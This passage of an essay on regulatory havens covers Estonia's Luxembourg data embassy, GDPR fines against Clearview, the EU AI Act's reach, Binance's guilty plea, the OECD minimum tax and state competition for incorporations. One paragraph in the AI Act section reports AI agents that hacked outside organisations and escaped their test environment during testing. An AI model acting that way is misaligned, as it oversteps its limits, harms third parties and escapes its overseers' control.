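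Recognition brought Antigua several years of income from the industry, a hearing before judges whom the United States had agreed to accept, and a ruling in its favour, but it did not open the American market to Antiguan companies or keep Cohen out of prison. A small state that brought such a case today might not even get a final ruling. The United States has blocked appointments to the Appellate Body for years, leaving it with no members, so the losing side can prevent a final ruling by appealing. The hundredth refusal came on 25 September 2026, according to *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* (McLoone, 2026).

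### Estonia's servers in Luxembourg

Estonia moved data abroad for the opposite reason, to keep its own government running. Its public services depend on digital records, and it wanted copies that would survive an attack on its servers at home. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations (1961) protects embassies and their archives, but it is unclear whether this covers servers in a data centre. Estonia did not want to be the first to test the question in court, as its representative Laura Kask explains in Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data*, so it signed a treaty with Luxembourg in June 2017.

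The treaty appears in full in Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi* (2017), the bill that put it before Luxembourg's parliament. No Luxembourg official may enter the server room without Estonia's approval, except in a fire or similar emergency. The equipment is immune from all legal process. The data count as Estonian state archives, which nobody may search or seize, and the room's communications are treated like an embassy's. Estonia pays rent, and Luxembourg must guard the premises as well as its own.

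Siim Sikkut, the Estonian government's chief information officer, told Euronews (2019) that the arrangement made the room "our territory, our jurisdiction". But Luxembourg's government told its parliament that the data centre is not legally an embassy, that the Vienna Convention does not apply to it, and that the treaty gives no person immunity. An Estonian technician who committed a crime in the server room could therefore be tried in a Luxembourg court. Estonia may not use the premises for any other purpose or in breach of international law, so it could not rent space there to a gambling site. The treaty also does not bind third countries through which the data pass.

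As a guest, Estonia is in a much stronger position than HavenCo was. Either government can end the treaty, but only with 24 months' notice, whereas Lackey says he lost everything within days. Disputes that the two governments cannot settle by negotiation go to three arbitrators, and if the governments fail to appoint them, either can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to do so. Once the treaty ends, Luxembourg may hand the equipment and data only to Estonia's authorised representative. If Luxembourg cannot identify one, as might happen after an invasion, it must protect the data as it does its own archives until a legal representative of Estonia appears.

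Monaco opened a similar site in Luxembourg in July 2021, according to the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*. Governments that want to attract foreign AI data centres have since taken an interest in the arrangement. It suits states because they can sign treaties and offer something in return. A private company in the same building gets only the protection of ordinary Luxembourg law.

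### Servers and flags

Some hosting firms do shelter criminals, and since 2025 governments have acted against them more often. In February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia imposed sanctions on Zservers, a Russian firm they accused of serving the ransomware gang LockBit, and Dutch police took 127 of its servers in Amsterdam offline. In November the three governments sanctioned another Russian host, Media Land. Russia does not extradite its citizens, so the owners are fairly safe while they stay there. Their servers are safe only where the local police leave them alone, and sanctions make it harder for the firms to pay suppliers and collect from customers. Such firms often resume under new names, so these measures are more likely to raise their costs than to close them.

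Shipowners do not have to hide in this way, because other states agreed in advance to respect the flag, as the Saiga ruling against Guinea showed. States needed that agreement because the high seas belong to no state. They have never needed a similar one for servers, because a server nearly always stands on some state's land, where that state's law already applies. No general treaty makes the law of a server's location the only law governing what it sends abroad. The United States had made something close to such a promise to Antigua for one service, but withdrew it after losing the case Antigua brought. States therefore remain free to apply their own law when a foreign server reaches their residents, and many have laws that bind foreign sellers.

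## How states reach those who have left

A state cannot send its police after a company that has moved abroad, but the company usually keeps something within the state's reach, such as customers, a bank account or an executive who travels. States apply their law to foreign conduct that has effects at home, make rules for anyone who sells into their territory, and put pressure on the intermediaries a foreign firm relies on. They also impose sanctions and make agreements with one another. Port state control combines two of these tools, because states agree on common conditions for ships that enter their ports.

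### Effects at home

Under the effects doctrine, a state may apply its law to conduct abroad that is meant to have, and does have, substantial effects on its territory. The *Lotus* judgment left room for this, and American judges developed the idea in competition law. In the 1930s several European aluminium producers and a Canadian one set up a Swiss company that set each member's production quota. From 1936 their sales to the United States counted towards the quotas. In 1945, in a case against the American producer Alcoa, Judge Learned Hand held that such an agreement, though made abroad by foreign companies, broke American law if it was meant to restrict imports and did so.

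Other governments resented this. In 1980 Britain passed an act that lets ministers forbid British firms to hand documents to foreign authorities and stops British courts from enforcing American awards of triple damages. But in 1988 the European Court of Justice similarly accepted that the European Community could apply its competition law to foreign wood-pulp producers who had carried out a price agreement within the Community.

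The doctrine lets a state apply its rules, but does not help it collect a fine. Courts generally refuse to collect another state's fines or taxes unless a treaty or statute requires them to, so a regulator needs assets it can seize in its own territory.

### Europe's data rules and the Clearview fines

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, reaches companies abroad through Article 3 (*CHAPTER I General provisions*). A company with an establishment in the Union must follow the regulation when it processes personal data as part of that establishment's activities, wherever the processing takes place. A company without one must follow it when it handles the data of people in the Union to offer them goods or services, paid or free, or to monitor their behaviour there. The regulation therefore covers a Brazilian shop that advertises to customers in Lisbon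 and an American advertising firm that tracks what people in France read online. Koloßa (2020) analyses this reach as a question of a state's power to make rules.

Only the part about goods and services is a market-access rule, which a company can avoid by not selling in Europe. The part about monitoring also binds companies that sell nothing there, so it relies on effects in Europe, and it has proved much harder to enforce.

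Clearview AI, an American company, says it has collected more than 60 billion images, which its software searches to identify a face. Regulators in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands fined it nearly €100 million in total, according to TRT World's *Austria becomes latest battleground against Clearview AI*. The Austrian privacy group noyb says Clearview has paid none of these fines and has no establishment in the EU. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria, where executives could face prison. The threat of prison could work better than a fine because executives may want to visit Europe.

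Britain's regulator fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022 and ordered it to delete British residents' data. A tribunal held in October 2023 that British data law did not apply to the company, but a higher tribunal reversed that ruling two years later. Clearview argues that the law covers only companies that do the monitoring themselves, while the regulator answers that collecting and organising the photographs is monitoring, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*. Clearview's lawyer said that all 236 of its clients are police, military or other law enforcement and security bodies. The campaign group Privacy International argues that serving foreign police does not exempt the company, according to Rijo (2026), *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, published during the October hearing. Even if the regulator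 wins, it will still have to collect the fine from a company that would lose no British customers by refusing to pay.

A company with European offices cannot ignore a fine so easily, but it can delay paying. When a company operates across the EU, the data regulator in the country of its main European establishment usually takes the lead, and many American technology companies have chosen Ireland. The Irish regulator has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines, but companies have paid barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). The regulator cannot collect a fine until a court confirms it.

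### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act covers any provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose AI model on the Union market, wherever the provider is based. It also covers providers and users of AI systems outside the Union if the system's output is used inside it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*. Suppose a Spanish company sends job applications to a contractor outside the Union, which ranks them with an AI system and sends back only the ranking. Nobody has sold or run the system in the Union, but the Act still applies to the contractor and the system's provider.

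*Recital 22* of the EU AI Act describes an arrangement of this kind and says the rule is meant to prevent companies from getting round the Act. The recital refers to output that is "intended to be used" in the Union, while Article 2 refers only to output that is used there. If the contractor's client forwarded a ranking to Paris without telling anyone, the contractor would fall under the Act on the wording of Article 2, but not on that of the recital. Judges use recitals to interpret a law but cannot let them override its articles, so relying on the recital would be risky for the contractor.

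The output rule covers AI systems, meaning finished applications. The duties on general-purpose models, which can serve many applications, begin only when a provider places a model on the Union market. A developer could therefore train a model abroad and keep it for its own research without taking on those duties. Article 2 also exempts military and national security uses, and research, testing and development before release, except testing in real-world conditions. A company can largely stay outside the Act if it does without European customers, but a company that wants them may find it simpler to follow European rules everywhere.

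### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The European Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities supervise most other systems, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The clearest use of the output rule, on systems like the one ranking the Spanish company's applicants, cannot begin until the rules for high-risk systems apply on 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems built into regulated products, those rules apply from 2 August 2028.

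For general-purpose models, the AI Office can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require corrections and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the Union. The Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The first formal requests for information went out in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. More than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data had to explain how they complied with copyright rules. Developers of some of the most advanced models received questions about safety and security.

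A harder case involves AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that hacked outside organisations during testing. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating and that it was unclear whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment. The companies could point to the exemption for testing before release. The Act does cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase normally means a planned trial, so it fits an accidental escape poorly. The Commission has a better argument if the model was already on sale in the Union.

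By 24 November the Commission had sent both companies further questions about the number of incidents, their effects in the Union and the changes the companies had made (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). So far it had only asked for information, but several civil society groups urged European leaders to go further, with evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary.

### Banks, payment firms and app stores

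A state can put pressure on a domestic bank or payment firm that serves a company abroad, even if it has no authority over the company itself. Services that a departing firm cannot do without and that other states control are known as chokepoints.

American prosecutors could not close the offshore betting sites that Antigua had licensed, so the United States targeted their payments. A 2006 law made it a crime for a betting business to accept payments for unlawful online bets, and required American banks and card networks to adopt procedures for blocking such payments. PartyGaming, a large operator listed in London, left the American market within days. PokerStars and Full Tilt Poker stayed, and in 2011 federal prosecutors accused them of disguising gamblers' payments as purchases of jewellery and golf balls from fake online shops. The government seized their web addresses, and in 2012 PokerStars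 agreed to pay $731 million to settle the case.

States can also reach those who have left through their cloud providers. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, a provider subject to American jurisdiction must hand over data it controls if a valid order requires it, even if the data are stored abroad. Renting a foreign server from an American company therefore gives little protection against an American court.

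The EU is using app stores and search engines in a similar way. On 2 December 2026 it banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The same day, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Apple and Google have a great deal to lose in Europe, so the EU can put pressure on them even when the apps' makers are anonymous or far away.

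The same method lets governments punish people without a trial. In December 2010 Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped processing donations to WikiLeaks, which had published secret American diplomatic cables, although no court had convicted it of anything.

### Sanctions

Sanctions forbid dealings with named people, firms or countries. The main American sanctions law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, lets the president freeze property and ban transactions after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat. Much international trade uses dollars, and dollar payments commonly pass through banks in New York, so American sanctions can also apply to deals between foreigners.

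In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to moving dollars through the United States for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba, and agreed to pay about $8.9 billion. French officials complained that the transactions were legal under European law. Since 1996 an EU statute has forbidden European firms to comply with certain American sanctions, and the EU extended the ban in 2018 after the United States renewed its sanctions on Iran. The French oil company Total left Iran anyway, because losing access to American finance would have cost it far more than it could earn there.

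### Binance

Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, avoided a fixed base in its early years. It started in China in July 2017 and moved to Japan after Chinese authorities banned such exchanges that September. Japan's regulator warned it in March 2018 for operating without registration, and it announced a move to Malta. In February 2020 the Maltese regulator said it had never authorised Binance. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, maintained that the company had no headquarters, while its main holding company was in the Cayman Islands. The Cayman regulator said in 2021 that Binance was not authorised to run an exchange from there either.

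A ship with no nationality is almost unusable, but the cryptocurrency exchange Binance grew for years without accepting any state as its regulator, because customers needed only an internet connection to use it. That access also allowed any state where it had enough customers to claim authority over it.

In 2019 Binance opened a separate American exchange and said it would block Americans from the main one. Prosecutors alleged that it kept its most valuable American customers on the main exchange and helped them hide where they were. Because the main exchange matched buyers and sellers automatically, it also let Americans trade with people in Iran, which broke American sanctions.

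On 21 November 2023 Binance pleaded guilty to violating sanctions law and the Bank Secrecy Act, which requires checks against money laundering, and to running an unregistered money transmitting business, according to the IRS's *Binance and CEO plead guilty to federal charges in $4 billion resolution* (2023). The company agreed to pay $4.3 billion, a $1.8 billion fine plus $2.5 billion in surrendered proceeds, according to Shearman's *Historic Penalties For Cryptocurrency Exchange's AML-Related Violations* (2023). The law firm Reed Smith notes that Binance also accepted an independent monitor. Its chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, pleaded guilty too, agreed to pay $50 million and resigned. The US Department of Justice quoted a senior official summarising its position: "if you serve U.S. customers, you must obey U.S. law."

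Zhao lived in the United Arab Emirates, which had no extradition treaty with the United States, but he flew to Seattle to plead guilty. He and Binance probably judged that staying away would be worse, since as a fugitive he could not have travelled freely and banks would have been reluctant to deal with the exchange. The settlement let Binance keep operating, according to InvestmentNews' *Binance to pay $4.3B in settlement as firm, CEO plead guilty* (2023). Zhao served about four months in prison, and President Trump pardoned him in October 2025. The main American securities regulator also dropped its civil case, according to HuffPost Greece's *Η Binance «ψηφίζει» Ελλάδα για την Ευρώπη* (2026).

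Abu Dhabi's financial centre now regulates Binance's global platform, which it licensed through three companies that began regulated operations on 5 January 2026, according to The National's *Historic progress in cryptocurrency and blockchain* (2026), a promotional article. To keep operating in the EU, Binance needed a further licence by July 2026. A licence from any member state is valid throughout the Union. Binance applied in Greece, which had not yet issued one, while Germany had issued 45 and the Netherlands 22. Co-chief executive Richard Teng said the licence is much the same everywhere and that he preferred Greece for its workforce and security, according to The Business Times' *Binance bets on Greek labour, security for EU growth, co-CEO Teng says* (2026).

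The American case made it costly for Binance to have no regulator at all, but the company still chooses its regulators from among the states willing to license it. Newspapers reported in early 2026 that Binance's own investigators had found $1.7 billion in transfers involving Iranian and Russian actors. Teng called the reports misleading.

### The 15% minimum tax

The United States could act alone against Binance because it controlled access to American customers and banks. A single state has a harder time taxing profits that a multinational records in a tax haven. If it taxes them heavily, the company may move its headquarters abroad.

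More than 140 jurisdictions have tried to solve this together through the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Crowe's *OECD Pillar 2 Side-by-Side Package* explains that their agreement sets a minimum effective tax rate of 15% in each jurisdiction where a large multinational operates. It covers groups with yearly revenue of at least €750 million. If a group pays less than 15% somewhere, a state can charge a top-up tax for the difference. Each state adopts the rules in its own law and collects its own tax, so no court has to enforce a foreign tax demand.

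Suppose a French group records €100 million of profit in a haven that taxes it at 5%, and has no staff or equipment there. The haven collects €5 million. The top-up is

(15% − 5%) × €100 million = €10 million.

The haven may collect the €10 million itself through a domestic top-up tax. If it does not, France collects the money from the parent company under the income inclusion rule. If the parent's country has not adopted that rule, other countries where the group operates can collect it under the undertaxed profits rule. The group pays €15 million in every case.

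A haven that keeps its rate at 5% therefore saves the group no tax and lets other governments collect €10 million. The haven is better off charging the full 15% itself. Ireland and the United Arab Emirates, among others, have adopted domestic top-up taxes.

On 5 January 2026 the participating jurisdictions, 147 according to Danes (2026) in *Pillar Two*, agreed to exempt groups with American parents from both the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule. The exemption applies from 1 January 2026, but EY (2026) reports that these groups still owe any domestic top-up tax that a haven charges. No other country had qualified for the same treatment at that point, according to the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2026). The concession followed a G7 announcement and an American decision to drop a proposed retaliatory tax, Section 899, as the accounting network RSM explains.

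The official justification is that the United States already has a minimum tax on its companies' foreign profits. That tax depends on a company's average rate across countries, whereas the international one applies to each country separately. Suppose an American group earns €100 million in the haven, taxed at 5%, and another €100 million in Germany, taxed at 30%. Its average rate is 17.5%, high enough that the American minimum tax would probably add nothing. If the haven has no domestic top-up tax, the group pays €35 million in all, while a French group with the same profits pays €45 million.

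The exemption also changes the haven's incentives. If a haven waives the top-up on a French group, France collects the money, but an American group may keep it, and the haven may attract more American business as a result. Alvarez & Marsal expect domestic top-up taxes to become the main way of enforcing the minimum, which would leave enforcement against American groups largely to the havens.

Some American companies had put off preparing for the tax, hoping governments would weaken it, according to Bloomberg Government's *'Side by Side' Global Tax Deal Tests Pillar Two's Staying Power*. Others had invested early in complying. The concession probably rewarded the companies that waited.

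### How long the replies took

The table counts from a year in which each exit route began to grow to the year of an effective reply.

| Exit route | Start of growth | Effective reply | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open ship registries | 1949: the first ship joins Liberia's register | 1982: the Paris agreement on port inspections | 33 years |
| Shifting profits to havens | 1997: a US tax rule makes it easier to route profits through foreign subsidiaries | 2024: the first countries apply the minimum tax | 27 years |
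| Offshore crypto exchanges | 2017: Binance opens | 2023: Binance pleads guilty | 6 years |

Even the shortest delay would have been too long to deter the firm in the opening section's example. That firm gained a net 25 million from moving and lost 4 million for each year that other states shut it out of their market. If exclusion was certain but began only after t years of the ten, the threat worked only if

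4 × (10 − t) > 25,

which means t had to be less than 3.75 years. A slow state can therefore lose firms even when they all expect it to act in the end.

Delay also gives the haven time to build a business it will want to defend. By the time governments agreed on the 1986 treaty on ship registration, the open registries were large enough to help keep it from taking effect.

States responded fastest where one large state could act alone. The minimum tax needed agreement among more than 140 jurisdictions, and two years after it took effect one powerful member obtained an exemption. But with only three cases, this pattern could easily be chance. Governments may have responded faster to exchanges because they feared money laundering more than low taxes or cheap crews.

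The dates are also debatable. States took 57 years to respond to open registries if the count starts with Panama's registration law of 1925. But the American government approved of some of the early transfers to Panama, so not all of that delay was slowness. The table leaves out routes that failed before states needed to respond, such as HavenCo, which probably makes states look slower than they are. It also omits routes that still lack an effective response, such as the false flags of the shadow fleet, which makes states look faster.

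## Whether competition among states lowers standards

The slow responses to havens would matter little if competition among states improved their laws, as some economists and lawyers believe. Others think it lowers standards in every state. The two sides have argued mostly about American towns and companies, and they have often meant different things by "better" law.

### Tiebout's towns

The case for competition goes back to Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*. The economists Richard Musgrave and Paul Samuelson had argued that no market could determine how much a government should spend on public goods, such as defence, which people enjoy whether or not they pay. People asked how much they want these goods have a reason to understate it, to lower their taxes. Tiebout replied that local services are different because a family choosing a suburb compares schools, parks,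 police and taxes, and its move reveals what it wants, much as a purchase does.

Tiebout made seven assumptions. People move freely, know what every town offers and have many towns to choose from. Jobs do not tie them to a place, as if everyone lived on dividends. No town's services help or harm its neighbours. Some resource in each town is fixed, so each has a best size, at which its services cost least per head. Towns below that size try to attract residents, and towns above it try to lose them. Tiebout's example of a fixed resource was a 600-yard beach in a town whose 13,000 residents need 500 yards. Twice as many people would need 1,000 yards, so the town's population cannot double.

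Tiebout then relaxed some of his assumptions. If a town's lifeguards win higher wages, residents who rarely swim will move only if the tax they would save elsewhere is worth the cost of moving. The higher that cost, the worse the match between people and towns. He also accepted that a town gains when a neighbouring town sprays its trees against Dutch elm disease and suffers when a neighbouring town has poor policing. He thought a wider authority might have to take over where such effects are large.

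The theory is fragile even for towns. In *A Critique of Tiebout's Theory of Local Public Expenditures*, Bewley (1981) proved a rigorous version of it only under special assumptions that make public goods "essentially private". When he relaxed them in several natural ways, he found cases where people never settle into a stable pattern, or settle into one that leaves everyone worse off than necessary.

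Ship registers satisfy one of Tiebout's assumptions better than towns do, since changing a flag is much easier than moving a family, but they violate two others. A shipowner can pick a careless register and live elsewhere, while a family that picks a poorly policed town has to live there, and any oil the ship spills can wash up on a third country's coast. A register also has no fixed resource, like a town's beach, to limit its size. Liberia can take another thousand ships without crowding the ones it has, so a few registers can attract most of the world's fleet.

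### Cary, Winter and what investors will pay

In 1974 the law professor William Cary, a former chairman of the main American securities regulator, argued that Delaware was leading a race to the bottom. He reasoned that states earn money from incorporations and managers have the most say in where a company incorporates, so states please managers at shareholders' expense. A state that protected shareholders better would lose companies. Cary wanted Congress to set minimum standards, according to *Corporate Law History* (2026), a survey by Southern Methodist University's Cox Corporate Governance Initiative.

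Ralph Winter, another law professor, replied in 1977 that Cary had left out the people who buy the shares. If a company would be worth $100 million under a strict law, and another state's law lets managers take $5 million for themselves, investors who understand this will pay only $95 million under the second law. The founder who sells the shares bears the loss, so she has a reason to choose the strict state. On this view, states that offer bad law attract few companies, and competition raises standards.

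Kahan (2023), in *The State of State Competition for Incorporations Revisited*, finds that the two camps disagree less than the phrases "race to the top" and "race to the bottom" suggest. At the bottom, managers would have taken everything and shares would be worthless, which is not the case. At the top, managers would either have no influence or want exactly what shareholders want. Lucian Bebchuk of Harvard, the scholar now most identified with the pessimists, claims only that managers will choose a law that lowers the company's value if the loss is not too large relative to their own gain. Suppose a law costs the company $5 million and gives its chief executive $1 million. If she owns 1% of the shares, she loses $50,000 on them and is still $950,000 ahead. If she owns 30%, she loses $1.5 million on them, ends up $500,000 behind, and prefers the better law.

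An executive's large shareholding does not always protect the other investors. An executive with many votes can more easily push through a move to another state, and can later sell the shares as a block at a higher price if the new law makes control more valuable. Kahan therefore doubts that a company run by a large shareholder will reliably choose the law that maximises the company's value.

Winter's argument is strongest before a company first sells shares to the public, because the owners then get a lower price for their shares if they choose badly. After that, reincorporating in another state requires the approval of the board and the shareholders, so managers can keep a law that suits them by doing nothing. Bebchuk's side adds that managers can propose whichever law benefits them most, as long as shareholders don't lose by it. Kahan calls the result a "crawl upwards", because each move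 raises the company's value slightly while managers keep most of the gain.

Kahan doubted that pension funds and other large investors regularly approve harmful moves, because they vote on the same question at many companies and can buy advice. He noted in 2023 that shareholders had not widely opposed reincorporations. The narrow votes in 2026 at companies without a dominant shareholder suggest that this has changed, which is some evidence that investors examine the destination's law.

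### Do states compete at all?

Both sides assumed that states want companies to incorporate with them. To check how much states stood to earn, Kahan and Kamar (2002), in *The Myth of State Competition in Corporate Law*, calculated the yearly tax that each state would charge a company with 100 million authorised shares and $600 million in assets. Only Delaware and Georgia would have earned more than $1,000 a year from incorporating such a company if it did no business in the state. If the company already did business in the state, no state except Delaware would have earned more than an extra $20 a year by also incorporating it.

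Nevada, supposedly Delaware's closest rival, had about 250 public companies, about 200 of them headquartered elsewhere. Those 200 each paid an $85 annual fee, or $17,000 a year in total. One-off fees from newly listed companies added an average of $9,200 a year, so Nevada earned about $26,200 a year from its supposed campaign to rival Delaware.

Local lawyers might have wanted the work even if the treasury earned nothing, but Kahan and Kamar estimate that Delaware's position brought its lawyers only about $227 million in legal business in 2001, roughly the revenue of one large law firm outside New York. Other states had not built courts to match Delaware's either. The business courts that several states opened after 1992 kept juries and mostly heard ordinary contract disputes, and a North Carolina newspaper reported that the court there was short of money. When states passed laws against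 hostile takeovers, they were usually protecting a local employer.

Roberta Romano, who treats corporate law as a product that states sell, found that states earning a larger share of their revenue from franchise tax adopted new corporate laws sooner. She took this as a sign of competition. Kahan and Kamar answered that, outside Delaware, companies owed this tax for doing business in a state, wherever they were incorporated, so a state could not have raised more of it by attracting incorporations. Romano also notes that other federal systems have nothing like Delaware, so federalism alone does not seem to produce a haven for companies.

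Kahan and Kamar also argued that states that do not compete for companies write their laws for local managers, and that Delaware has to partly match those laws. They concluded that Delaware would protect shareholders better if other states did compete. So far the opposite has happened: when Texas and Nevada campaigned openly for companies in 2025, Delaware responded by making it harder to sue controlling shareholders. This may be because the new competitors were courting founders who control the vote and choose a state in their own interest.

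Mark Roe of Harvard argued in 2003 that Delaware's main competitor in making corporate law is the federal government rather than other states. Congress and the federal securities regulator can replace state law on any subject they choose, as Congress partly did with its rules on audit committees after the energy company Enron collapsed. Roe thought that Delaware's judges and legislators take this threat into account when they make law. In the 1970s, for example, Delaware's courts became stricter about deals that forced out small shareholders while federal officials were considering their own rules, then relaxed once the pressure had passed. If Roe is right, some of the apparent effects of competition among states come from the threat of federal intervention. Federal rules have given shareholders considerable protection since the 1930s, while the protections in state law have weakened only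 modestly since 1900.

### What share prices show

If investors care about the law of a company's home state, that law should affect the company's value. In 2001 Robert Daines compared listed American companies using Tobin's Q, the ratio of a company's market value to the cost of replacing its assets. A company with a market value of $130 million and assets that would cost $100 million to replace has a Q of 1.3. After allowing for industry, size and growth prospects, he found that companies incorporated in Delaware had a higher Q than others. Kahan and Kamar reported that, on the evidence available at the time, the choice of state affected a company's value by several percentage points. American public companies were then worth about $16 trillion, so each percentage point amounted to about $160 billion.

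Guhan Subramanian repeated the comparison for a later period, 1991 to 2002, and separated companies by size. Small companies incorporated in Delaware were worth more than small companies incorporated elsewhere until 1996, but not afterwards. Larger companies, which made up 98% of his sample by value, showed no Delaware advantage in any year.

The SMU Cox Corporate Governance Initiative summarises two objections that later critics also raised to the method. First, better companies may tend to choose Delaware, in which case researchers would wrongly attribute the companies' quality to its law. Second, researchers usually estimate the cost of replacing assets from accounting records, which introduces errors that bias the results. In 2023 Robert Rhee used a sample of 413 Fortune 500 companies to argue that Delaware law makes at most a marginal difference to a typical large company.

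Event studies avoid some of these problems by following the same company over a short time. They compare a share's movement on the day of an announcement with the movement expected given the overall market. SMU Corporate Governance Initiative's *Cross-firm empirical evidence* (2026) covers 47 announcements of a proposed move, most to Texas or Nevada. On average the shares did 0.22% worse than expected, with 22 rising and 25 falling. If moving had no effect, an average at least this far from zero would arise by chance about 60% of the time.

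The sample is too small to show that moving has no effect. Individual reactions varied so much (their standard deviation was 2.86%) that the true average could plausibly lie between about −1.1% and +0.6%. Governance researchers typically expect effects of 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points, which a sample this size would usually fail to detect. The sample also includes only companies that announced a move, so it leaves out those whose boards dropped the idea because they expected investors to object.

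The data also need more checking. At the time of publication, the researchers still had to verify the announcement dates of 30 of the 49 companies on their list. They had already found that a 37% fall in Sonoma Pharmaceuticals' share price, three days before the company disclosed its move, followed a discounted share sale. One table gives averages of −1.11% for Texas and −1.66% for Nevada. These two states account for 44 of the 47 announcements, so their averages are inconsistent with the overall average of −0.22%.

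Another event study, by Kenneth Khoo and Roberto Tallarita in 2025, looked at SB 21, which loosened Delaware's corporate law. It estimated that the 1,000 largest Delaware companies lost about 1.4% of their value, or roughly $700 billion, relative to expectations around the bill's announcement. The estimate rests on one event that affected every company at once, so other news from those days could explain part of the loss. If the estimate is roughly right, investors lowered share prices in response to weaker protection, as Winter said they would, and Delaware passed the law anyway, as Cary would have predicted.

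All these studies measure only whether shareholders gain or lose. A law that lets a company pay less for the harm it does to strangers could raise the company's share price, and would then count as a success by this measure.

### A game with two states

A simple model illustrates when states would be tempted to undercut each other. Suppose two states each have 100 clients and charge each client either 10 or 6 a year. If both charge the same fee, no clients move. If one charges 10 and the other charges 6, m clients move from the more expensive state to the cheaper one. The table gives one state's yearly revenue.

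| | Rival charges 10 | Rival charges 6 |
|---|---|---|
| State charges 10 | 1,000 | 10(100 − m) |
| State charges 6 | 6(100 + m) | 600 |

Undercutting a rival that charges 10 pays only if

6(100 + m) > 1,000,

which means that m has to be above about 67. If the rival already charges 6, keeping the higher fee pays as long as

10(100 − m) > 600,

which holds when m is below 40.

Suppose two states each have 100 clients paying a fee of 10, and each can cut its fee to 6. If only 30 of a state's clients would move for the lower fee, a state that cuts alone earns 780 instead of 1,000. If its rival has cut, a state earns 700 by keeping its fee at 10 and 600 by matching the cut. Each state therefore charges 10 whatever the other does. If 80 would move, a state that cuts alone earns 1,080, and its rival earns 200 unless it cuts too. Both therefore cut, and each earns 600, which is 400 less than if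 neither had.

At 50, the result depends on what each state expects the other to charge. If both charge 10, neither will cut its fee first, because its revenue would fall from 1,000 to 900. But two states that both charge 6 will also stay there, since raising the fee alone would reduce revenue from 600 to 500. Between 40 and 67, states can therefore keep the fee high by trusting each other, and an agreement to do so needs no penalties. But if one government miscalculates or panics and cuts its fee, the other will probably follow, and neither can then raise its fee alone without losing revenue. Above 67, the agreement needs a penalty that outweighs the gain from cheating.

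The model assumes that the states compete only once. If they compete every year and there are 80 mobile clients, the state that cuts gains 80 in the first year and loses 400 in every year after its rival matches the cut. A government that looks a few years ahead may therefore still hold back, while an official who expects to leave office next year may make the cut.

Companies often change states less than the easy paperwork would suggest. Kahan cites a count of 373 listed companies that changed their state of incorporation from 1991 to 2001, about 34 a year. That was roughly 0.3% of the 10,000 to 12,000 public companies each year. By that standard, existing companies put little pressure on Delaware, which can charge far more than other states without losing them. Companies that have yet to incorporate can choose a state much more freely, because they don't have to leave another one.

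The result changes when one state is small. Suppose it starts with 10 clients while its rival has 100. It earns 100 at the high fee of 10, so cutting the fee to 6 raises its revenue if at least seven clients move to it. If 30 move, the small state's revenue rises from 100 to 240. The large state's falls from 1,000 to 700, but it would get only 600 by matching the cut, so it keeps the high fee. Both fees are then stable, and no race follows. Liberia in 1949 was in much the same position as the small state, and so was Delaware when it undercut New Jersey in 1899.

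### When strict rules spread

Stricter rules can also spread from one jurisdiction to others. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect. American law let California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the federal ones, and later let other states adopt California's limits. The market was too large for carmakers to ignore, and once they had built cars to the stricter standard, they had less reason to resist it elsewhere. German carmakers that already met American limits supported tighter ones in Europe, where some of their competitors had not yet invested in meeting them.

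Vogel's mechanism works best for rules about the product itself. California can ban a car for its dirty exhaust much more easily than for pollution from the foreign factory that made it, and trade law has often made bans of the second kind difficult to defend.

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, extended the idea to the European Union in a 2012 article and a 2020 book, both called *The Brussels Effect*. She gives five conditions under which one jurisdiction's rules become global standards without a treaty. Its market must be too large for companies to abandon. Its officials must have the expertise and powers to enforce the rules, and they must want strict rules. The rules must apply to something that cannot easily leave, such as consumers. Finally, companies must find it impractical or too expensive to follow one standard there and another elsewhere.

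The fourth condition explains why a large market is not enough. When Sweden taxed share trades in the 1980s, much of the trading in its biggest companies moved to London. Europe could impose privacy rules on companies that serve its residents because the residents stayed where they were. It has less power over companies like Clearview, which sells nothing there.

Apple's phones illustrate the last condition. When the European Union required a common charging socket, Apple changed the iPhone everywhere, because making two versions of the hardware would have been wasteful. When another European law required Apple to allow rival app stores on the phone, it did so in 2024 only for users in the Union, since it can use software to check where a customer is. A business that can cheaply separate its European customers from the rest will usually do so, and then only those customers are covered by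 the stricter rule.

Vogel and Bradford use "the top" to mean the strictest rule, while Winter uses it to mean the law that makes companies most valuable, which may be quite permissive. A strict rule can be a bad one, and large firms sometimes welcome it because smaller competitors cannot afford to comply.

### What decides the direction

The two-state game understates the temptation in one respect, because a state that cuts its fee pays for the cut itself. A state that relaxes a safety rule can go on charging 10. Suppose that the laxer rule does damage of h per client within the state's own borders. Undercutting then pays if

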